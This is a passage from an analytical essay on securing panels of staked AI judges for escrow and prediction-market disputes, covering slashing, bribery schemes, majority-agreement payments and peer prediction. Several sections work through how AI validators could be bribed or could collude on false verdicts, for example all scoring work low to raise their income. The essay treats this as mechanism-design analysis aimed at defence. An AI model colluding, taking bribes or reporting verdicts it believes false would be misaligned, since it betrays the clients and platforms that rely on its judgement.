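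Restaking does not create security, though. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of markets can pass this test only if their combined requirements do not exceed the total deposits, and the same limit applies without restaking. The forty escrows from the earlier example, with $400,000 in dispute and a simple majority, need $800,000 in deposits whether or not the operators restake. Restaking only saves operators from dividing their money among the cases in advance. If the deposits fall short because earlier cases have tied them up, some markets wait for a later round. A market too large for the total deposits goes straight to the trusted reviewer.

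### Why these conditions are enough, and what they assume

The proof divides the gain from an attack among the attackers and shows that no attacker's portion is larger than what slashing takes from it. Consider a corrupted market that needed a stake of r and received W. Charge each attacker r/W for every dollar it voted with. The attackers voted with at least αW, so the charges add up to at least

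(r/W) × αW = αr = π

and cover the whole gain.

Since W is at least r, the charge is at most one dollar per dollar voted. Since no voter's load exceeds its deposit, an attacker's total charges over all the corrupted markets are also at most its deposit. Slashing takes the smaller of everything the attacker voted with and its whole deposit, so each attacker loses at least its total charges. Summed over all attackers, the total gain is therefore at most the total loss. This holds for a coalition of any size attacking any combination of markets, regardless of payments between members.

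The mathematics is sound but relies on strong assumptions. One is that every question has a correct answer, which voters learn as soon as they pay to check. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets because slashing voters for missing the correct answer makes no sense if there isn't one. The model also leaves out honest mistakes, so π/α doesn't include their cost to honest operators, which made up most of the fee in the single-operator example.

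The proof also depends on the timely appeals and reliable reviewer mentioned earlier. A briber who can't afford the panel will consider bribing the reviewer instead, so the scheme is only as secure as the reviewer. The panel then serves to save the reviewer's time, since most cases never reach the reviewer.

Finally, π has to be a true upper limit on what an attacker can gain from corrupting a market. Open interest may understate that gain because it leaves out bets placed elsewhere on the same event. The proof also assumes that corrupting several markets brings in no more than the sum of their separate limits. This assumption might fail if the attacker has bet that the platform's own token will fall, because five wrong verdicts would cause a panic even if a single one could look like an accident.

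### When the winning vote counts as the truth

On UMA and Augur, no higher authority reviews the vote, so the rules can punish only the losing side. An attacker with enough stake to win therefore never pays the penalty and only has to tie up αW temporarily. Larger deposits make an attack harder to finance, but a successful attacker still loses nothing to slashing.

*ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, posted on a forum for Ethereum researchers, proposes that random panels of depositors vote on each market. Voters in the minority would lose 2% to 15% of their stake, and most of that money would go to the majority. The proposal estimates that, for a $10 million market, an attacker would need about $52 million in ether to gain $5 million and would risk losing $8 million, so the attack did not seem worth the risk.

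A reader replied that the attacker would lock up the $52 million rather than spend it, since a successful attacker would get all of it back. The attacker could also work out beforehand whether it had a majority and would attack only if it did, so the $8 million was hardly at risk. It would also collect the honest voters' penalties, which the reader put at $17.25 million. That figure is too high because it assumes that every honest depositor votes, whereas the proposal's panels have at most 2,000 members. But the reader is right that a successful attacker would gain money rather than lose it, and the proposal's author accepted the objection. The author suggested sending the forfeited money to a treasury, so that the attacker would not receive the penalties, but the attacker would still get its deposit back.

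### The value of the attackers' own tokens

The usual reply is that attackers would lose money themselves. Voters on UMA and Augur stake the platform's own token, which loses value if people stop trusting the platform. Someone who needs 65% of the votes must control a lot of those tokens and would bear much of the loss.

How well this works depends on how far the price falls. If a wrong verdict worth $650,000 made the token worthless, $1 million of stake would be enough, as before. If the price fell by 10%, attackers with 65% of the stake would lose only 6.5% of its total value, and the total stake would have to be $10 million. Liu and colleagues also object that the fall in price bears no relation to the gain from any particular market and provides no money to compensate victims.

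Bribery weakens the defence further because the bribe goes to one voter while the fall in price affects every holder. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, an analysis published by the venture capital firm a16z crypto, gives an example. In it, nine operators each stake $2,000 in the platform's token and earn $10 for an honest vote. There is no slashing, and the token becomes worthless if an attack succeeds. A briber promises each operator $11 for voting for the wrong answer if the attack fails, and $1 if it succeeds.

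| Operator's choice | If the attack fails | If the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bribe | $2,010 | $0 |
| Take the bribe | $2,011 | $1 |

An operator who takes the bribe is a dollar better off in both columns. If all nine operators reason this way, the attack succeeds and the briber pays $9 in total. Researchers call this a P + ε attack, because the bribe only has to exceed the honest payoff by a tiny amount.

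The table omits the case where an operator's own vote decides the result. If exactly four of the other eight have taken the bribe, the ninth operator ends up with $2,010 if it refuses and $1 if it accepts, so it should refuse. The cheap bribe works only on voters who think their vote won't change the result. Thousands of small token holders can reasonably believe that, but it is a risky assumption on a panel of nine. The token-value defence is therefore strongest when a few large holders decide, since each has a lot to lose and knows its vote could decide the result.

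Large holders can also protect themselves by selling the token short, which means borrowing tokens, selling them, and buying them back after the price has fallen. *Mitigating game theoretic vulnerabilities in Chainlink*, a student paper by Dekker, Ersoy and Erkin from Delft University of Technology, points out that the profit could equal or exceed the loss on the attackers' own tokens. Its remedy is a fork that strips the attackers of their tokens, much as Eigen Labs proposes. If the market accepted the fork as genuine, the price would hold and the short sale would earn nothing. That is a big assumption, and nobody can test it before an attack.

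An AI court loses this defence if operators post bonds in anything other than the platform's token, such as ether or dollars. As a16z crypto notes, the price of ether would hardly move if restakers attacked one small service that relied on their deposits.

A stake-weighted vote would need slashing to make it expensive to buy. On a blockchain where an attack requires the holders of a third of the stake to sign two conflicting records, a16z crypto calculates that slashing raises the cost of corruption from almost nothing to at least a third of the total stake. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) finds that automatic slashing alone does not give a blockchain security in proportion to its stake, because the attackers control the process that enforces the penalty. This result concerns blockchain validators, not AI judges, and does not cover penalties enforced from outside, for example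 by a court.

### Bribery that costs more than the deposits

So far, the stake at risk has limited the size of the bribes a panel can resist. Chainlink, a network of oracle operators best known for supplying prices to smart contracts, claims in its 2021 white paper that with a better design, a briber would have to spend many times the operators' combined deposits to corrupt a panel.

The white paper considers several kinds of briber. Some pay anyone who reports falsely, and some pay only if the false report wins or if nobody raises an alarm. A "prospective" briber makes the offer before a random draw and pays whoever the draw selects. This matters for courts that choose jurors by lot, because secret or random selection stops a briber from approaching jurors one by one but not from publicly promising to pay any juror who votes a certain way. The bribe has to outweigh only the deposits of the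 jurors drawn, not those of the whole pool.

In Chainlink's design, n operators each deposit d and report whether a statement is true, and the majority answer becomes the report. If that report is wrong, the operators can raise an alarm in a randomly assigned order, and a second committee, which the paper assumes to be correct, reviews the case. The first operator to raise a justified alarm collects the deposits of everyone who reported falsely, which come to more than dn/2. Operators also post a separate deposit, which they lose if they raise a false alarm.

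Any operator might get the chance to collect this reward, so the briber has to offer every one of them more than dn/2 to keep quiet. The total is more than

n × dn/2 = dn²/2

If 100 operators each deposit $20,000, the combined deposits are $2 million, the reward for an alarm is about $1 million, and a briber needs about $100 million to silence the whole panel. With 300 operators, the briber needs $900 million. If all the operators who raised an alarm had to share the reward, each could expect only about $20,000, and a briber could silence the panel for little more than $2 million.

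Paying one informer a large reward is a good idea, but the $100 million figure depends on having 100 independent operators. Since the total deposit is D = dn, the formula is equivalent to D × n/2, so splitting the same $2 million among 1,000 operators would raise the claimed protection to $1 billion with no additional deposits. If ten firms each ran ten of the 100 operators, the briber would have to silence only ten firms at about $1 million each, or $10 million in total. The design therefore requires knowing who is behind each account, which stake-weighting was supposed to make unnecessary.

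The design is also vulnerable when contracts act on a report before any review. A group that controls a majority of the operators will be first in the queue more than half the time. It could profit from a false report, then raise the alarm itself and collect its own members' forfeited deposits. Burning part of the forfeited money would make this expensive, but it would also reduce the reward for honest informers.

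The claim depends most on the second committee. Dekker and colleagues show that if the committee is corrupt, the same rules reward false reports and punish true ones. Chainlink suggests choosing the committee's members from the longest-serving operators, who would want to protect their future income. Users can't see how much income those members expect, so they can't tell how large a bribe the committee would resist. Bribing it might cost far less than $100 million. Chainlink described its formal proof as still in progress, and the proof would in any case assume that the committee is correct.

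Chainlink's deployed system is much more modest. Chainlink (2023) set the penalty at 700 of its LINK tokens for each operator on a single price feed, the one for ether in dollars. It set the reward for a valid alarm at a fixed 7,000 LINK, which does not grow with the number of operators. According to Chainlink, alarms in the first version concerned whether the feed met its uptime requirements. The 2023 version kept similar conditions, so the penalty applies when the feed stops working, not when it gives a false price.

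Ordinary token holders, who make up most of the stakers, cannot lose their stake. According to Matrixed.Link, a company that runs Chainlink nodes, these holders had 40,875,000 LINK staked on 24 October 2026, node operators had about 1.65 million, and the rules had not changed since launch. About 96% of the staked tokens were therefore not subject to any penalty. The system is not a test of the claim that the cost of bribery grows faster than deposits.

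### Stake as a measure of accuracy

A panel may be wrong even if nobody can bribe it. Supporters of stake-weighting argue that people with more money at risk take more care, so their votes should count for more. Tsoukalas and Falk test this argument with a formal model in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing* (2020). Each token holder in the model receives noisy information about a product's quality and votes on a score, and the tokens gain value if the combined score is accurate.

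Holders with more tokens generally put in more effort because they gain more when the platform is accurate, but they would work just as hard if every vote counted equally. Weighting votes by stake usually does harm, because a well-informed voter with few tokens counts for too little. Voters can cancel out this error by exaggerating or toning down their scores, but only if they all understand the rules and are willing to misreport. If even one voter simply reports what it believes, the correction fails, and the platform would generally do better with equal weights. Accuracy also gets worse as holdings become more unequal. The model covers scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts and has no slashing, so it applies only loosely to a bonded panel. Still, most people would want an AI judge to report what it believes, and stake-weighting works badly with such voters.

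Weighting votes by stake can make a panel less accurate, as in this example of three judges who make their mistakes independently. The first is right 90% of the time and has staked $10,000. The other two are each right 60% of the time and have staked $60,000 and $30,000. If votes count by stake, the judge with $60,000 has a majority alone, so the panel is right 60% of the time. If each judge has one vote, the panel is right whenever at least two judges are, which is 79.2% of the time.

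The best rule weights each judge by the logarithm of its odds of being right. In a panel of three, one judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and two who are right 60% of the time each have odds of 1.5 to 1. Their weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first judge outvotes the other two even when both disagree with it. This is the correct result because, if neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the first judge's answer are still 9 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. It would take six 60% judges, all in agreement, to justify overruling the first judge. Since the first judge always decides the result under these weights, the panel is right 90% of the time.

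But the most accurate rule is also the easiest to corrupt. A briber must bribe the second judge under stake-weighting, the first and third under equal votes, and only the first under accuracy weights. If a reliable reviewer slashes every corrupt voter's full stake, the bribe must exceed the stake shown below for each rule.

| How votes count | How often the panel is right | Stake a bribe must outweigh |
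|---|---|---|
| By stake | 60% | $60,000 |
| One vote each | 79.2% | $40,000 |
| By log-odds of accuracy | 90% | $10,000 |

A platform could avoid this trade-off by setting each judge's weight by its accuracy, then requiring a bond in proportion to that weight. Controlling a given share of the vote would again put the same share of the bonds at risk, and π/α would apply as before. For the $10,000 escrow, the bonds would have to total $20,000, with about $14,600 from the first judge and $2,700 from each of the others.

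To weight votes by accuracy, the platform must know how accurate the judges are. A hundred cases with known answers would easily separate a 90% judge from a 60% one, but the cases that people dispute may be harder than the test, and good judges may be no more accurate than weak ones on them. An operator could also earn a high weight honestly on small cases and then sell its vote on a large one. *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets* raises this possibility about its own reputation scores. Accuracy weights also bring back the problem of fake accounts, since a weak judge could open six accounts and outvote the best judge.

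The judges' independence matters as much as their accuracy, because equal votes help only if the judges differ. If the second and third judges ran the same model and always made the same mistakes, they would form a permanent majority under equal voting, and the panel would be right 60% of the time instead of 79.2%.

Stake-weighting also tends to let a few large voters decide the outcome. Reading a file costs the same whether the voter has staked $1,000 or $1 million, so large voters are the cheapest to recruit per dollar of stake. To keep rewards low, Liu and colleagues add voters in order of cost per dollar staked, starting with the lowest, and often need only one or a few large ones. Their security proof still holds because it depends on the amount staked, not the number of voters. But a panel of one provides no second opinion, and where no reviewer can overrule the vote, a single large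 holder can choose the outcome.

One proposed way to restrain large holders is to let a voter's weight grow with the square root of its stake, so that 100 times the money gives only ten times the influence. A large holder can get around this by splitting its deposit among many accounts. Suppose 10,000 honest voters stake 5 ether each, or 50,000 in all. Under the square-root rule their combined weight is about 22,360, so an attacker with 22,400 accounts of 1 ether each would outvote them. If votes counted in direct proportion to stake, the attacker would need more than 50,000 ether. The square-root rule would therefore cut the price of a majority by more than half, unless the honest voters split their deposits too.

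## Penalising judges who disagree with the majority

The stake requirements in the last section protect a verdict only if someone can later establish which votes were wrong. For many questions nobody has the authority to do that, so the scheme instead slashes whoever voted against the majority. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) describes it as common for the answer with the most stake to win. Whether this penalises wrong answers depends on why the judges agree.

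### Truth as a meeting point

Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, explains the idea with two prisoners in separate rooms. The guards give both the same list of eight numbers, including 14237, 59049 and 100000, and release them only if they pick the same one. Two random picks would match one time in eight, but most people choose 100000 because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to think so too. Buterin argues that the truth stands out in the same way. Detectives question suspects separately because truthful accounts match without planning, while liars have to agree on every detail beforehand.

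In the simplest version, each judge earns P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. If everyone tells the truth, no judge gains by changing its vote alone, which makes truth an equilibrium. But agreeing on any falsehood is also an equilibrium. If everyone expects the panel to say that the freelancer's checkout page works, a judge who reports that it fails earns nothing, even if the page does fail on the phone.

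An observer can't tell from the votes alone which equilibrium the panel is in. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) compares a case where the truth is B and 20% of voters are attackers or have taken a bribe with one where the truth is A and 80% of voters are lying. In both cases, 80% vote for B and the voters who chose A lose money.

The argument that judges will vote truthfully therefore depends on how people behave when they can't talk to each other, and it weakens when they can. Buterin accepted in 2014 that a group with 49% of the votes could probably break the scheme by announcing a false answer in advance, because others would follow for fear of being in the minority. He thought a group with 1% could not, but he didn't settle what share would be enough.

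Judges can even earn more from a false verdict than from a true one. In *PolyLink*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) propose a network whose validators use AI models to score the work of other AI models. A smart contract takes the median score and slashes any validator whose own score is too far from it. The validators receive whatever payment the worker loses through a poor score. At the settings in the paper's tests, they share 30% of the payment if they award full marks and 86% if they all give a score of 0.2 out of 1. Validators who all gave 0.2 to work that deserved full marks would nearly triple their income, and none would be slashed, because every score would match the median. In their security argument, Liu, Cao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that fewer than a third of validators are dishonest, but they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

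### The judge's choice

Suppose a judge earns 1 for voting with the majority and loses 2 for voting against it. It has read the file and is 90% sure that the answer is X, but it thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will say Y. On average, a vote for X earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1

and a vote for Y earns

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1

So the judge should vote for Y, which it thinks is almost certainly wrong. Its 90% confidence appears in neither sum because the payment depends only on what the others say. If m is the chance that the majority says X, R the reward and L the penalty, the advantage of voting for X is

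(2m − 1)(R + L)

Voting for X pays less than voting for Y whenever m is below one half, and a larger penalty widens the gap. If the penalty were 20 instead of 2, the gap would be 8.4 instead of 1.2. At that penalty, the judge would expect to lose money whichever way it voted, so it would do better to decline the case.

The judge's confidence still matters if it helps predict the other votes. Suppose the panel has five other judges, each right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent. Their majority is correct 94% of the time. A judge who is 90% sure of X can then expect the majority to choose X about 85% of the time, and an honest vote earns 0.56 on average. Penalising the minority works reasonably well under these conditions, which is why it can seem sound in theory.

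Penalising disagreement can also deter laziness. Lesaege and colleagues derive the fee and deposit that make it worthwhile for a human juror on Kleros to read the file. On a panel of three, reading might take $5 worth of effort and lead to the winning answer 80% of the time. With a fee of $6 and a deposit of $12, a juror who reads then earns 86 cents on average, and one who flips a coin loses 84 cents. But if the court sides with freelancers in 70% of cases, a juror who always votes for the freelancer earns $3.62 without reading anything, more than four times as much as the juror who reads. The deposit would have to rise to about $40 to make this unprofitable. The calculation assumes that the other jurors are honest and vote independently.

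### Judges that run the same model

It is a strong assumption that AI judges err independently. Jurors in Nairobi and Cusco may misread a contract for different reasons, but models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors. Only controlled tests can measure how much their errors overlap.

Suppose six of the nine operators on a panel run the same popular model, which is right 85% of the time and gives all six the same answer, so their answer is always the majority's. Another operator can run either that model or a better one that is right 95% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. With the popular model, the operator always agrees with the majority and earns 1 per verdict. The better model agrees with the popular one only 81.5% of the time, so with a loss of 2 for each disagreement, the operator earns an average of 0.445 per verdict. More than three quarters of those losses come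 from cases in which the operator was right and the majority was wrong.

An operator that wants to make money will therefore run the popular model, even if the better one costs no more. Once the remaining operators do the same, the panel is unanimous in every case but still right only 85% of the time. It is also easier to corrupt, because a freelancer who finds wording that misleads the popular model wins every vote without bribing anyone.

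In PolyLink's tests, a large language model used as the judge caught 49 of 50 degraded answers but also flagged 6 of 50 good ones. A much smaller scoring model caught 33 and wrongly flagged one. If most validators used the large model, its mistakes on those good answers would set the median, and the contract could slash the validators who had scored them correctly. PolyLink's security argument assumes that honest validators' scores are close to the truth and does not cover errors they share.

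### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The original version of the attack costs even less than the $9 that the briber in the last section spent to capture nine operators. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits it to Andrew Miller. If the true answer is 0 and the briber wants the panel to say 1, the briber promises everyone who votes 1 a payment of P + ε if the majority votes 0, and nothing if the majority votes 1.

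| Judge's vote | If the majority votes 0 | If the majority votes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | P | 0 |
| 1 (false) | P + ε | P |

As before, the false vote pays more in both columns unless the judge's own vote decides the result, but a briber who succeeds now owes nothing. The briber only has to make the promise believable, for example by locking money in a smart contract, and gets that money back if the attack succeeds. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) distinguish blockchain bribes paid for following instructions from those paid only if the attack succeeds. Miller's bribe is the reverse of the second kind, since it compensates voters only if the attack fails.

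The simplest defence is to raise the deposits. In a design by Paul Sztorc, voters in the minority lose more as the vote gets closer, up to their whole deposit when the panel splits almost evenly. To win over nine operators who have each staked $2,000, the briber would have to promise more than $18,000 in total instead of about $100. The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, but fewer people can finance the promise, which Buterin thought might be enough protection.

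Another reply is to let each panel decide which judges on the previous one to reward, so that the briber has to corrupt every later panel. Buterin found this fragile because, if the briber can afford to buy even one distant panel, judges on the panel before it will expect the false answer to win and vote for it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier panel, back to the current one.

Judges could also try to cheat the briber by having 51% vote truthfully while 49% take the bribe. The briber would have to pay, and the judges as a group would earn the most. But each of the 51% would earn more by switching, so the arrangement is unstable. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* describes a related defence in Truthcoin, Sztorc's voting system, where honest voters earn most when the minority is large. This gives voters a reason to promise to join an attack and then vote honestly, which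 makes cartels built on promises unreliable. The defence does little against a contract that pays only for votes cast.

Kleros has some field evidence, all from human jurors. In a pilot project, jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed a "doge", the dog from an internet meme. Attackers submitted pictures of cats and used smart contracts to guarantee conditional bribes. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, jurors cast 163 votes under a guaranteed bribe and took the bribe in about a fifth of them. In the largest round, they voted 98–24 against the cat. In another dispute, jurors accepted the cat 2–1 in the second round, but a community member appealed, and a third panel that was offered no bribe rejected it 14–0.

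That result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The pilot had only 49 juror addresses, and most jurors who faced several bribes either always accepted or always refused, so the 163 votes represent far fewer independent decisions. Kleros, which has an interest in the result, suggests that the jurors wanted the project to succeed, found the bribe hard to understand, did not trust the contract or thought the sums too small. AI operators would have less trouble understanding the offer, since a model can read a bribery contract in seconds.

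Kleros' payment rules also make the bribe harder to finance, because a juror who alone sides with the eventual winner collects the deposits of everyone else in that round. With M jurors, the briber must promise each of them more than M − 1 deposits, or more than M(M − 1) in total. If each deposit is $12, that total is $72 for a panel of three and almost $47,000 for a panel of 63. In the dispute that ended 98–24, the attacker avoided this problem by offering the bribe only in whichever round turned out to be the last, since no later panel could then reward a lone dissenter. However, this meant that jurors in earlier rounds could not count on being paid.

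### When nobody checks

So far, the chance that somebody catches a wrong verdict has been a fixed number. In an optimistic scheme, that chance depends on challengers, who have to pay to check files. If cheating is rare, they find nothing and stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again.

Jiasun Li, in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, models this as a game between an attacker and a challenger. Applied to verdicts, the attacker is an operator who gains π from a wrong verdict but pays a penalty of T if the challenger checks. Checking costs the challenger c, and catching a wrong verdict earns a reward of t. The penalty exceeds the gain, and the reward exceeds the cost of checking.

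Neither side can settle on one course of action. If the operator never cheats, the challenger should not check, and if the challenger never checks, the operator should cheat. If the operator always cheats, the challenger should always check, and then the operator should stop. The only equilibrium is for both to act at random. The operator cheats with probability c/t, at which the challenger's expected reward exactly covers the cost of checking. The challenger checks with probability π/T, at which the operator's expected penalty exactly cancels its gain. The chance of an uncaught wrong verdict is therefore

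(c / t) × (1 − π / T)

Suppose a wrong verdict earns the operator $10,000, the bond is $20,000, checking costs $20 and the reward for a successful challenge is $2,000. The operator cheats 1% of the time and the challenger checks half of all verdicts, so 0.5% of verdicts are wrong and uncaught. Doubling the bond to $40,000 leaves cheating at 1% but halves checking, which raises uncaught wrong verdicts to 0.75%. Doubling the challenger's reward instead would cut cheating to 0.5% and uncaught wrong verdicts to 0.25%. Self-interested challengers check less when the fine rises but their reward does not. Becker advised replacing checks with larger fines, but he assumed that the state chooses how often to check.

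Cheating is rarer if the challenger also loses from a wrong verdict. If an uncaught wrong verdict costs the challenger τ, Li's formula for the chance of cheating becomes c/(t + τ). When the challenger is a client who stands to lose $10,000, the chance is 1 in 600. An escrow with two attentive parties is therefore much safer than a question whose answer affects nobody in particular.

Li's model leaves out honest mistakes, which can make it profitable for challengers to check every verdict. At the same costs, and with a reliable review that rewards challengers for exposing any wrong verdict, this happens when the honest error rate exceeds 1%. Challengers would then also catch operators who cheat. Checking everything would be profitable if an AI judge had a 5% error rate, but not at 0.1%, where challengers would find almost no errors. More accurate models could therefore leave a scheme more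 exposed to bribery.

Optimistic systems have nonetheless run for years without obvious collapse. Li attributes this to their designers no longer relying on self-interest alone. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, assumes in its documentation that at least one validator behaves well. The documentation for Prysm, a program that Ethereum validators run, describes hunting for slashable offences as "meant to be an altruistic action". Both examples involve checking computations and records, which gives a definite result. A volunteer who checks an AI verdict on a contract may also have to argue about whether the verdict was right.

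### Cases with known answers

A system can give challengers a reason to keep checking by planting wrong verdicts of its own and rewarding whoever spots them. Li shows that this arrangement has an equilibrium in which challengers always check and operators never cheat. The platform has to fund the rewards, because nobody loses a bond over a planted error. If it plants one wrong verdict in every hundred and offers a $2,000 reward, it pays an average of $20 per verdict, the same as the cost of a check. If only the first finder gets paid, challengers race each other and duplicate the work. Paying all of them costs more, and Li notes that issuing new tokens to cover it would make users pay through inflation.

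The same method can reduce the pressure on judges to vote with the majority. The platform could mix in test cases whose answers it already knows and pay for the correct answer on those, while still paying for agreement on the rest. The judge who is 90% sure of X but expects the majority to say Y then does better to vote for X, but only if more than a third of all cases are tests, which would waste a lot of work on questions already answered. The platform could instead ignore the majority and pay only on test cases, scaling up the rewards and penalties to make up for the unpaid cases. If 5% of cases were tests, the reward would be 20 and the penalty 40. Operators would need much larger bonds but would have no reason to guess what other judges think.

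Testing operators with cases whose answers are known works only if someone trustworthy supplies the answers and operators can't tell a test from a live case. Hiding the difference may be hard on a public blockchain, where anyone can see whether $10,000 is waiting in escrow. Cases with undisputed answers are also likely to be easier than real disputes. A freelancer who offers $2,000 for a favourable verdict shows the operator that the case is live. Test cases can therefore catch careless operators but not bribed ones, unless the platform sends out fake bribes too.

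### Secret votes and larger panels

A juror on Kleros seals a vote by submitting a hash, which is a code computed from the vote, the juror's address and a random number. The juror later reveals the vote and the number so that a smart contract can check them against the hash. A juror who fails to reveal a vote loses at least as much as one who votes with the minority, so jurors who expect to be in the minority gain nothing by staying silent.

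A sealed vote stays secret only if the juror wants it to. A juror can publish the random number early, prove how they voted without revealing the number, or sign a contract that burns a deposit if they vote differently. Lesaege and colleagues propose letting other people challenge such jurors in a special court, because no automatic rule could cover every method. Votes also become public in the end, so a briber can check how a juror voted. Secrecy protects even less with AI judges, because an operator who wants to know how a popular model will vote can run that model on the case file.

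Appeals change what a judge has to predict. Kleros roughly doubles the panel at each appeal, much as GenLayer does with AI judges, and the outcome of the last appeal determines who pays in every round. Jurors therefore have to guess what a larger panel would decide, when most of its members may not yet have been drawn. This can make it worthwhile to dissent. Suppose one juror on the panel of three, with $6 fees and $12 deposits, knows that the other two will vote for the wrong answer. A juror who dissents collects all three fees and both of the others' deposits, or $42, if an appeal reverses the verdict. Dissenting has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a reversal is above 25%.

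Someone has to pay for an appeal, which at $6 a juror costs $42 for a panel of seven and $90 for a panel of fifteen. Kleros lets outsiders pay in return for a share of the other side's stake if the side they back wins. This gives people with no interest in a case a reason to read it, but only if they expect the larger panel to agree with them.

Whether an appeal to a larger panel corrects a wrong verdict depends on the pool of judges. If 60% of the pool would answer correctly and their votes are independent, a panel of three is right 65% of the time, a panel of seven 71% and a panel of fifteen 79%. If only 40% would answer correctly, the same panels are right 35%, 29% and 21% of the time. Appeals are a good defence against an unlucky draw or a few bribed jurors, but they make a wrong verdict more likely if most of the pool runs a model that misreads the disputed clause.

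### Splitting the currency

For such cases, Buterin proposes a fork, like the one Eigen Labs suggests, so that users make the final decision instead of the judges. After a vote, deposits stay frozen for an hour. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can raise an alarm by depositing, say, 50P. The system then splits into two copies, each with its own currency. One copy treats the majority's answer as correct and takes the alarm-raiser's deposit, while the other treats the opposite answer as correct and pays the alarm-raiser from the majority's money.

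If users always abandon the false copy, a judge who sees everyone else voting for a falsehood can earn P by joining them or 55P by voting truthfully and raising the alarm, so agreeing on a falsehood is no longer an equilibrium. This result depends entirely on the assumption about users, which Buterin calls "maximally generous". Users would have to find out the truth for themselves, which is the work they wanted the judges to do. Programs that can't investigate would follow whichever currency had the higher price, on the theory that people prefer to hold the currency of the honest copy.

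Lesaege and colleagues point out that a close final vote on Kleros could mean an attack, a deep split over how to read contracts or an honest disagreement about one case, and that splitting the community over an honest disagreement would do needless harm. They propose letting token holders say how much support a breakaway copy would need before they would join it. Each copy can have its own voting tokens, but a split can't duplicate the $10,000 in escrow, which has to go to either the client or the freelancer.

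### Paying for informative agreement

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. The best known is peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. It pays each judge for how well their report predicts another judge's report, rather than for agreeing with it.

Suppose nine in ten online shops meet their agreements, and each judge assesses a shop correctly 80% of the time. A judge who finds a fault should think the shop is probably fine, because faults are rare and judges make mistakes. The chance that a second judge also reports a fault is 38.5%, so if the payment rewarded agreement, the first judge would report no fault. If the first judge finds no fault, the chance that the second reports one is 21.6%. Peer prediction uses this difference. It converts the first judge's report into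 a forecast that the second will report a fault, 38.5% for "fault" and 21.6% for "no fault", and scores that forecast against the second judge's report.

The judge who found a fault believes the 38.5% figure, so a proper scoring rule makes reporting it the judge's best choice. If the rule takes a share of the stake equal to the forecast's squared error, honesty is worth about $28 to that judge on a $1,000 stake.

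The platform has to know how common faults are and how accurate the judges are, which is hard for a new court. The method also has bad equilibria. If all judges always report "no fault" without reading the files, each loses about $47 per $1,000 staked, compared with an average of $187 when all are honest. No judge gains by being the only one to report a fault.

*A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a payment method that does not require the platform to know these figures. Each judge gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the judges predicted. If 30% report a fault when the average prediction was 15%, that answer earns a bonus even though most judges disagreed with it. This could protect a judge who is right and knows that its view is unpopular. The method needs many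 judges who start from the same background beliefs, which a panel of five can hardly provide.

Later versions compare reports across many cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), for instance, propose paying judges for agreement on the same case, minus the agreement expected on unrelated cases. Judges who always report "no fault" agree 100% of the time on both, so they earn nothing. In the shop example, honest judges agree 68% of the time on the same case and 61.5% on different cases, so they earn a reward for the 6.5-point difference.

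But suppose an operator runs the same model as the judge it is compared with. The two always agree on the same case and agree 61.5% of the time on different cases, so the operator is rewarded for the difference of 38.5 points, about six times as much. The payment can't distinguish shared knowledge from shared error. Multi-case payments solve the problem of judges who don't read the file, but they give operators an even stronger reason to run the most common model.

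Judges' outside interests are a more general obstacle. *Evidence Markets* rejects peer prediction for its own purposes because the method's guarantees generally require judges to have no interest in the outcome, and the people checking evidence in a market may also be betting on that outcome. It cites a 2017 result by Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock that overcoming such interests essentially requires larger payments to the judges and higher transaction costs. In the shop example, if honesty is worth 2.8% of the stake to a judge who has found a fault, the stake must exceed about $70,500 to outweigh a $2,000 bribe to keep quiet.

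### One AI judge and many challengers

*Evidence Markets* proposes a market that settles bets without a majority vote. Traders bet on questions such as which AI model is better at a given task, and they earn money for submitting evidence, such as test questions. If no outside event will ever settle a bet, a weighted random draw picks the winning answer, and answers with more supporting evidence are more likely to win. A language model rejects evidence that is irrelevant, wrong or a duplicate.

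Traders who object to a ruling bid their stakes in an auction, and the winner argues the case before the same model again. Since there is no vote, a lone dissenter has to predict only whether a good argument will change the model's ruling, no longer what other judges will say. The paper argues that traders who know of an error will profit from disputing it and that others will expect no gain and stay out.

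That reasoning overlooks the traders' bets. A trader who would gain $10,000 from a reversal and has to risk a $500 stake has a financial incentive to dispute even a correct ruling if the chance of persuading the model is above about 5%. The auction also allows sabotage, because a trader who profits from a wrong ruling could outbid the honest objector, submit a weak argument and lose the stake on purpose. The ruling would then stand unless the rules allow another dispute. The paper calls for upper and lower limits on stakes to stop wealthy traders from dominating disputes, but does not say where to set them. Its proofs that traders do best by submitting honest bets and all their evidence assume that the gatekeeper has already filtered the evidence correctly.

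## Simulations of bonded AI panels

Simulations can follow a panel through hundreds of votes, whereas the formulas so far mostly cover one vote at a time. But the designer of a simulation has to choose how often the judges err, how many are dishonest and how wrong votes are identified, and those choices often determine the result.

### Paying auditors to agree

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network for checking the written reasoning of AI models. The network breaks the reasoning into small steps and sends each step to a panel of computer programs, language models or human experts, who vote to pass or fail it. A step passes if panel members holding about two thirds of the panel's stake vote to pass it. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to groups of AI agents that work together.

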